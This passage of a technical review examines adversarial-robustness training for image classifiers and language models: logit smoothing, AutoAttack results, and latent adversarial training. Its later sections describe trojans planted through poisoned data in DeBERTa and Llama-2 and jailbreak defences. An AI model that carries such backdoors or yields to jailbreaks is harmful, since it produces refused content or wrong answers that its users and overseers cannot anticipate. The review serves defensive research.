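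Their two methods were label smoothing and logit squeezing. Label smoothing moves some of each training image's target probability from the correct class to the others. With a smoothing parameter of 0.75 and ten classes, the correct class gets a target probability of 0.325 and every other class gets 0.075. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.325/0.075), or about 1.47.

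Neither label smoothing nor logit squeezing protected the network on its own. On digits, label smoothing alone slightly reduced robustness, because the gap between logits shrank as much as the gradients did. White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of the network trained with logit squeezing alone to 0.00%, although that network had also learned the task badly and classified only 64.14% of clean digits correctly. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, squeezing kept accuracy on digits as high as 76% under 40-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, smoothing and squeezing with noise gave about 50% accuracy under white-box iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. On transferred adversarial images, smoothing with noise gave over 73%, compared with 64% for adversarial training.

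These figures need the same caution as those of Kannan and colleagues. One of Shafahi and colleagues' digit networks used a squeezing strength of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it kept 72.44% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Mosbach and colleagues had used the same two values and measured 70.6% under their default 40-step attack, but the strong attack reduced this to 5.0%. The training runs differed, but there is little reason to expect Shafahi and colleagues' network to withstand the strong attack. The CIFAR-10 networks used a more aggressive version of the method, so Mosbach and colleagues' results apply less directly to them.

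If the program holds the shift constant when it differentiates, EAE training's hinge-like loss pushes the gap of a correctly classified image up until it reaches γ. This raises the numerator of the ratio, but nothing in the training rule limits the denominator. Label smoothing with a parameter of 0.75 would pull a gap of 3 down toward 1.47, while EAE training with γ = 3.63 pushes it up. The network can widen the gap by scaling up its last layer, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The formula therefore shows that EAE training has no built-in mechanism for doing what adversarial training does. It doesn't prove that EAE training fails, because a changed loss can still affect the input gradients indirectly, as smoothing did.

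### AutoAttack and the methods of 2024 to 2026

Since results depend so heavily on the attack's settings, researchers wanted a test that leaves the defender few choices. AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein in 2020, became the usual one. As Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, describe it, it combines four attacks:

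- APGD-CE, which is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-T, a targeted version of Auto-PGD.
- FAB-T, a targeted attack that looks for the nearest point on a decision boundary.
- Square, which uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Hidden gradients can cause the first three to fail, but not Square. RobustBench, a public benchmark, uses AutoAttack to rank defended networks under common rules. In recent papers, a ResNet-18 with PGD training has 46% to 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. That is well below the 67.29% accuracy of an adversarially trained network under the strongest attack in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests.

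Several recent methods add a term on the network's outputs to adversarial training. Fakorede and colleagues measure how far the probabilities of the other classes lie from that of the correct class:

M = √( Σₖ (pₖ − p_y)² / (C − 1) )

Here C is the number of classes. The cat picture, with probabilities (0.876, 0.118, 0.006), has M ≈ 0.82, while the tied logits (4, 4, 0) give about 0.34. Training rewards a wide lead by subtracting a multiple of M from the loss, but only when the correct class already leads, because otherwise a larger M could mean a more confident error. This restriction avoids the mistake in Algorithm 1, which shifts the logits of misclassified images as if they were correct.

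Like EAE training, this method rewards a larger lead for the correct class, but it does so on images that PGD has attacked. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.95% to 49.56% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.10% to 83.88%. The gain is small but probably not due to chance, because each figure is an average over three training runs that differed by about 0.1 points.

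Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, revised ALP. They argue that requiring clean and attacked images to have equal logits is too strict, so they divide each logit vector by its length before comparing them. If an attack changes the logits from (5, 3, 0) to (10, 6, 0), ALP's squared distance is 34, while theirs is zero because the two vectors point in the same direction. They also average the network's weights with those from earlier passes through the data, to keep the decision boundary from moving abruptly. With both changes, a ResNet-18 had 48.80% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.33% for PGD training.

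Their tables also include a modern test of ALP. On the same network, ALP had 52.37% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 2 points more than PGD training. Under AutoAttack the advantage disappeared, with 46.13% for ALP and 46.33% for PGD training. On a larger network, a Wide-ResNet, ALP still led by 1.9 points.

On the same Wide-ResNet, averaging the weights alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.78% to 48.35%. Adding ALP raised it further to 52.35%, and the length-adjusted version raised it to 53.83%. A penalty on the logits can therefore raise accuracy by about 5 points when it compares clean images with attacked ones.

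In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) return to training without attacked images, which takes less computation. They start from an ordinarily trained network and continue its training with some pixels masked. For each image that the network misclassifies or classifies with very low confidence, they find the pixels where the product of pixel value and input gradient is largest, and partly replace them with random noise. In a second version, they add a penalty on the variance of the logits, which is about 4.2 for (5, 3, 0), and a term that compares the masked image's output with that of a uniform grey-level image. The variance penalty resembles logit squeezing but doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logits.

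The next table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's output probabilities for clean and attacked images.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
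| Masking | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| Masking with logit terms | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |

Masking alone gives much higher accuracy than TRADES under two attacks that use the cross-entropy, but its accuracy falls to almost zero under an attack that uses the logit gap. Adding the logit terms fixes this weakness but lowers accuracy under APGD-CE by 40 points. An attacker can run all three attacks and keep whichever works, so the true accuracy under attack of the network trained with both masking and the logit terms is at most 36.92%, below the 42.27% limit for TRADES.

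The difference between 62.71% accuracy under PGD and 36.92% under APGD-CE is also suspicious. Both attacks maximise the same loss within the same budget, so the 26-point gap means PGD missed many errors that APGD-CE found. For TRADES, the two attacks agree to within 0.3 points. On the two other network designs in the paper, the combined method keeps at most 14.59% and 21.89% accuracy, while TRADES keeps up to 32.46% and 28.05%.

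Zhang and colleagues present these experiments as tests of a theory about input gradients and do not claim a complete defence. They did not run the full AutoAttack, so the result is untested against gradient-free attacks. Training without attacked images is appealing because the method takes about 30% of the training time of TRADES.

The table below sets the recent methods beside EAE training. All the accuracies are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

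| Method | Trains on attacked images? | Strongest test | Accuracy in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAE training (2021) | No | Transfer attacks | No white-box result |
| Wider probability lead (2024) | Yes | AutoAttack | 49.56% |
| Length-adjusted logit pairing (2025) | Yes | AutoAttack | 48.80% |
| Masking with logit terms (2026) | No | PGD, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR | At most 36.92% |

### A test that would settle the question

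A fair test of EAE training would begin with networks that differ only in their training method. On CIFAR-10, it would train ResNet-18 networks on the same schedule with four methods: ordinary training (γ = 0), EAE training at γ = 3.63, "Fast" training, and PGD training at 8/255. Each method needs several runs from different random starting weights. Four passes through the data may be too few for any method to reach its full effect, so the test should also include a schedule of about 100 passes, as in the recent papers. It should also include two versions of EAE training, one that holds the shift constant and one that differentiates through it, because the published algorithm allows both.

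The test should use white-box AutoAttack at 8/255 on all 10,000 test images, not just those that another network classifies correctly. A separate PGD attack with hundreds of steps, many starting points and several step sizes would guard against a search that gets stuck. The original transfer attacks should stay in the test as a check. A white-box attacker can also submit the transferred images, so an effective white-box attack should fool the network at least as often as those images do. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably hidden.

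Measuring the ratio of logit gap to gradient difference in each network would then show why the methods differ. If EAE training enlarges the gap and the gradients in proportion, the ratio will stay close to the ordinary network's, even if the gap is large.

An ordinary ResNet-18 is the lower reference point, with almost zero accuracy under these attacks. If the EAE network also falls to around zero, its earlier advantage came only from being unlike the networks that produced the test images. If it keeps even 20% or 30% accuracy under every attack, it offers real protection with no more computation than ordinary training, and the comparison with "Fast" training would show whether that trade-off is worthwhile. A fall to around zero seems much more likely, because clean logit pairing and logit squeezing also trained only on the logits of unattacked images, with Gaussian noise as an extra aid,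 and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0% and 1.7% under the strong attack.

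## Is a hidden layer a better place to perturb than the logits?

Perturbing the logits amounts to changing the loss, because no layer comes after them to process the perturbation. A perturbation of the last hidden layer h still passes through the weights W, and an earlier one passes through other layers too, so the network can learn to dampen it. Researchers call training on these hidden-layer perturbations latent adversarial training. On images, it helps most clearly against PGD when added to adversarial training on the input. It gave one image classifier no useful protection when used alone at the last hidden layer.

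### From a ball of features to an ellipsoid of logits

If an attacker adds a vector η to h, the logits become

W(h + η) + b = z + Wη

A change η to the features changes the logits by Δ = Wη. If the attacker must keep ‖η‖₂ ≤ ρ, the permitted changes form a ball, which W maps to an ellipsoid around z. The ellipsoid is long in the directions where W amplifies changes to the features and short where it doesn't.

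Suppose the network has only two features and no constants b. The first feature raises "cat" and "dog" equally, and the second separates them:

| Class | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Logit for h = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Dog | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A change η = (η₁, η₂) moves the logits by (4η₁ + η₂, 4η₁ − η₂, 0). The circle of radius ρ becomes an ellipse that extends 5.66ρ in the direction that raises both animal logits equally, but only 1.41ρ in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. With ρ = 0.5, the attacker can add (2, 2, 0) to the logits, a change of length 2.83 that leaves the gap at 2. The half-gap shift of Qian and colleagues, (−1, +1, 0), is half as long but lies outside the ellipse, because it requires η = (0, −1). An L2 limit of 1.42 on the logits would allow the half-gap shift but not the longer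 change.

Most networks have more features than classes. If the rows of W are linearly independent, the attacker can produce exactly those Δ for which

Δᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Δ ≤ ρ²

The network is linear after the last hidden layer, so the *DeepFool* formula gives the exact smallest change there that causes a tie, without a search. The distance to class j is (z_y − z_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖₂, where w_j is row j of W. In the example, this is 2/2 = 1 for "dog" and 5/√17 ≈ 1.21 for "truck". A perturbation at an earlier layer passes through nonlinear layers, so the attacker generally has to search with gradients.

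With two classes, training against the worst η at the last hidden layer is the same as subtracting ρ‖w_y − w_s‖₂ from the gap before computing the loss. If cat and dog were the only classes, ρ = 0.5 would reduce the gap from 2 to 1 and raise the loss from 0.13 to 0.31. Scaling up W doesn't help the network here, because the subtracted amount grows at the same rate as the gap, but scaling up the features does. If the earlier layers multiply h by ten and W shrinks to a tenth, the logits and the pixel change needed to cause an error stay the same for every image, but a tie between "cat" and "dog" now requires ρ = 10 instead of 1. A budget at a hidden layer therefore has a scale problem much like the fixed threshold γ's.

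Perturbing h instead of the logits doesn't guarantee that a matching image exists either. In a ResNet-18, for example, each entry of h is an average of ReLU outputs and can't be negative, so no image produces a vector with a negative entry.

### What the search costs

PGD at a hidden layer runs only through the layers after the perturbation. In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) count n − l + 1 layers per pass instead of n when the perturbation enters at layer l of an n-layer network. With 12 layers and five PGD steps, an attack on the input processes 60 layers in each direction, while an attack entering at layer 11 processes 10. The weight update adds another 12, for totals of 72 and 22, compared with 12 for the logit shift.

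Measured savings depend on the layer and the software. Altinisik and colleagues (2024) report that their method needs only 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training. The abstract of the conference version, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025), instead gives 25–33% as the reduction in GPU time, which would mean the method still needs 67–75%.

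### Learned perturbations at a hidden layer

The most direct comparison with logit perturbation concerns ordinary accuracy. In a May 2026 paper, Li extends class-level logit perturbation (LPL) to hidden layers and calls the new method Learning to Perturb Activations (LPA). Like LPL, LPA uses a PGD-style search to find one vector per class that raises or lowers the loss, but it adds the vector to the output of a hidden layer. The search takes three steps, with a smaller size limit at earlier layers because later layers can amplify the change.

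Li recommends perturbing a middle or later layer and uses the output of the third stage of a ResNet-110, which gave the lowest error on CIFAR-100. An automatic rule can instead pick the layer where the perturbation changes the average loss most. Perturbing several layers at once helped only slightly more than perturbing one, and training took about 2.5 times as much computation. The table shows test errors on unaltered images.

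| Training | CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.89% | 5.91% | 18.85% | 24.56% |
| LPL | 3.28% | 5.12% | 17.08% | 22.65% |
| LPA | 3.06% | 4.82% | 16.48% | 21.92% |

LPA outperforms LPL by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points but takes about 18% more training time on the ResNet-110. Using both lowered the Wide-ResNet's error on CIFAR-100 to 16.05%.

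The long-tailed results are harder to trust. At a class imbalance of 100:1 on CIFAR-100, Li reports 34.2% accuracy for LPA, 5.4 points above LPL. That puts LPL at 28.8%, but the original LPL paper reported an error of 55.75%, or 44.25% accuracy, at the same imbalance. LPA's best result is therefore ten points below LPL's published result.

Li also wrongly claims that LPA can reach a "strict superset" of the logit perturbations available to LPL. With C classes, a logit perturbation is a vector of C numbers, and direct perturbation can already choose all C freely, so no matrix W can add to the options, however many features the hidden layer has. Under size limits, the permitted sets differ in shape, and neither has to contain the other. In the cat example, (2, 2, 0) is inside the ellipse for ρ = 0.5 but outside the L2 ball of radius 1.42, while (−1, +1, 0) is inside the ball but outside the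 ellipse.

Perturbing an earlier layer gives more freedom if nonlinear layers follow it. A single η shared by all cat pictures can then change each picture's logits differently, whereas LPL adds the same Δ to all of them. The last hidden layer doesn't offer this freedom, because Wη is the same for every picture. It is unclear which case Li's experiments represent. The usual ResNet-110 for CIFAR has three stages, followed only by averaging and the linear map to the logits, so a perturbation after the third stage would be a logit perturbation with a differently shaped limit. But Li counts two more stages after the third.

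Li's explanation for the gains also has a gap. It treats lengthening the activation vector as equivalent to adding training data, and shortening it as the opposite. But moving h from (1, 1) to (1, 0) in the cat example shortens the vector while raising the loss from 0.13 to 0.70. The algorithm chooses changes by their effect on the loss, so they may lengthen or shorten the vector. Li did not attack the trained networks, so the results give no evidence about robustness.

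### Fragile layers inside robust networks

Adversarial training on the input can leave the inner layers easy to attack. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) used PGD to perturb various hidden layers of networks trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. They set the budget at each layer by measuring how much adversarial images changed that layer's values. These attacks lowered accuracy more than attacks on the input did. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they attacked later layers, the last of which was just before the logits.

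This fragility is partly due to a generous perturbation budget. Kumari and colleagues based the budget on the L∞ norm, so the attack could change every value in the hidden layer by the full amount at once. Real images may never produce such a change. The experiment also did not attack the logits, so it did not measure how fragile they are.

They then fine-tuned the networks on a weighted sum of two losses, one for PGD perturbations of the image and one for PGD perturbations of a hidden layer. As controls, they either continued ordinary adversarial training or replaced the hidden-layer attack with Gaussian noise. The next table gives accuracy under white-box PGD with 100 steps. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine.

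| Data set | More adversarial training | With hidden noise | With hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| House numbers | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

On CIFAR-10, two passes through the data were enough for a gain of nearly 7 points, and clean accuracy rose from 87.27% to 87.80%. On Restricted ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 2 points. Noise had little effect, so the direction of the hidden perturbation evidently matters.

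The figures are for whichever layer worked best on each data set, which favours the method. They also predate AutoAttack, and an advantage under PGD can vanish under AutoAttack, as it did for adversarial logit pairing. Even if the gains are real, they don't support replacing input attacks with hidden ones, because the training used both. Kumari and colleagues give a reason to keep both. The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its earlier and later parts. Training the later part to resist perturbations may lower one factor, but the earlier part can still amplify a small change in the pixels into a large one in the features.

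The same researchers also built an input attack called Latent Attack, which uses the weakness of the inner layers to find pixel changes, and found it about as effective as PGD. An attacker can therefore exploit at least some of the hidden layers' fragility by changing only the input.

### Turning hidden changes back into images

One way to deal with unreachable features is to convert them into images before training. *LADDER* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2022) fits a linear support vector machine to the last hidden layer's features to find a boundary between two classes. It then moves an image's features h perpendicular to this boundary, with a learned weight on each feature. A generator network, trained to reconstruct images from their features, turns the altered features into an image. The classifier then trains on both the original and generated images.

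The generator turns the altered features into a real input that a person can inspect, unlike a perturbed logit vector. But it is only approximately an inverse, so the picture's features may differ from the altered ones that produced it. The method also limits the change in the features rather than in the pixels, so the subject of the picture can change. In one series, a handwritten 2 gradually becomes a 3. Zhou and colleagues describe two of the intermediate pictures as ambiguous even to people, but training still labels them with the original digit.

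Most of the tests of LADDER use transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, LADDER had 85.92% accuracy on clean images, compared with 79.12% for PGD training. But its accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images was only 47.75%, compared with 69.37% for PGD training and 42.31% for an ordinary network.

In their white-box test on handwritten digits, PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.69% and the LADDER network's to 9.02%, while a network trained on FGSM images kept 76.28%. A version of LADDER that moved the features in random directions kept 8.52%, so choosing the direction added only half a percentage point. Zhou and colleagues still rank LADDER first because they average its rank over five attacks. Three of those attacks barely affected even the ordinary network, which kept over 90% accuracy against each.

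### Failures that nobody has found yet

If the aim is to protect against unknown failures rather than small pixel changes, features that no input can produce may be useful. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that developers can't search every input for errors, but a perturbation inside the network may trigger an error even if nobody has found an input that does. They acknowledge that real inputs can't produce every hidden state, but see the extra states as a way to cover failures that an input search would miss. Their threat model excludes attackers with access to the hidden layers. To avoid training on meaningless states, they keep each perturbed value between the smallest and largest values in the batch.

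One test used trojans, hidden rules that make a model give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. Each model learned eight trojans from poisoned training data, then trained further on clean data with input attacks, hidden-layer attacks or random noise in a hidden layer. For language models, the "input" attacks changed the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, because gradients can't directly alter text.

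An ImageNet experiment tested training that perturbs a ResNet-50 after its last block, just before the averaging that produces h. It measured accuracy on clean images, on images with triggers, and under 18 attacks not used in training. Hidden-layer training produced the best network for every balance of clean accuracy and robustness. Training on input attacks made most of the networks more vulnerable to the 18 new attacks. However, those 18 attacks didn't include FGSM or PGD, so the experiment doesn't show whether hidden-layer training alone protects against the attacks that EAE training is meant to resist.

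The language results were less consistent. For DeBERTa, which classified whether a text described an injury, perturbing layer 3 of 24 gave the most balanced results but not the best in every respect. For Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, perturbing layer 4 of 32 removed trojans better than perturbing the embeddings did with one data set but worse with another, although the trojans were the same. Some training runs entrenched the trojans further.

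Casper and colleagues chose each layer after preliminary experiments, and found that the wrong layer could give worse results than training on input attacks. They list the work of Qian and colleagues among earlier small-scale studies of latent attacks. Casper and colleagues' results for language models come from layers far from the output, so they can't be extended to the logits. Their ResNet-50 result is more relevant, since only averaging and a linear map W separate the perturbed layer from the logits. It still differs from perturbing the logits directly, because W shapes the perturbation and the attack searches for the worst case instead of stopping at a tie.

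### Choosing the layer by its intrinsic dimension

Altinisik and colleagues propose choosing the layer by its intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent variables needed to describe the vectors that real data produce there. BERT, a language model often used to classify text, represents each text with hundreds of values, but the vectors for real texts may vary in far fewer ways. If so, most perturbations move a vector away from the region that real data occupy. Altinisik and colleagues expect these "off-manifold" perturbations to improve robustness, and perturbations that stay within the region to improve ordinary accuracy.

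SMAAT estimates each layer's intrinsic dimension from the ratio of the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. It divides this estimate by the layer's width and perturbs the layer with the lowest result. For BERT and its relative RoBERTa, this was the last hidden layer. For image classifiers and language models that generate text, the layer was at or near the input, so SMAAT becomes standard adversarial training for these models.

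For BERT and RoBERTa, every layer up to h was frozen and only the classifier after it was trained, using PGD to perturb h. The table gives the average accuracy under three word-replacement attacks, on news topics and on film and business reviews. FreeLB++ is a rival method that perturbs the first layer.

| Model and training | AG-News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 34.2% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
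| BERT, FreeLB++ | 47.1% | 32.6% | 10.6% |
| BERT, SMAAT | 73.5% | 67.4% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.5% | 3.8% | 15.7% |
| RoBERTa, FreeLB++ | 55.8% | 18.1% | 39.9% |
| RoBERTa, SMAAT | 76.9% | 72.9% | 82.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within about half a point of ordinary training. These gains of 39 to 69 points are striking for a method that leaves every text's features unchanged. But the three attacks use changes in the model's scores to select which words to replace. A new classifier could defeat them by moving the boundary away from typical texts, or merely by making the scores less informative, as Random Logit Scaling does on purpose.

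AdvGLUE is a fixed collection of adversarial texts, none of which were computed against the new classifier. SMAAT raised average accuracy on it by only 5.6 points for BERT and 12.1 for RoBERTa, which gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. The tasks differ from those in the table, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The most relevant result for perturbed logits is a small experiment in the 2024 paper's appendix. Altinisik and colleagues applied adversarial training at the last layer of a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, and it did about as well on CIFAR-10 as ordinary training. The same was true for LLaMA-2-7B when judging the sentiment of sentences. The half-gap shift acts one linear map later and doesn't search for a perturbation, so this result makes it less likely that EAE training protects an image classifier. The result doesn't rule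 that out, because the two methods perturb in different directions and by different amounts.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Latent adversarial training has become a common idea for defending language models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it has been trained to refuse. Finding attacks on the input takes especially large amounts of computation for text, because words are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps along a gradient. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the method as the usual loop of finding attacks and training on them, except that the search is over the model's activations. The report also warns that for text it is unclear how to verify that a model has become robust, because the worst prompt is so hard to find. It describes robustness in image classification as largely unsolved after a decade.

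Casper and colleagues' method uses perturbations that simply raise the training loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the perturbations toward particular harmful behaviours. This resembles a targeted attack on a classifier and has a similar weakness, since a model that resists the chosen behaviours may not resist others.

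*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes this narrowness as a fundamental limitation of latent adversarial training. It proposes starting from simple harmful requests and searching the hidden layers for varied harmful responses, without specifying a target response. The paper reports that this broadened the range of behaviours covered in training and improved robustness without making the model less useful. The half-gap shift is extremely narrow by this standard, because its only possible outcome for each image is a tie between the top two classes.
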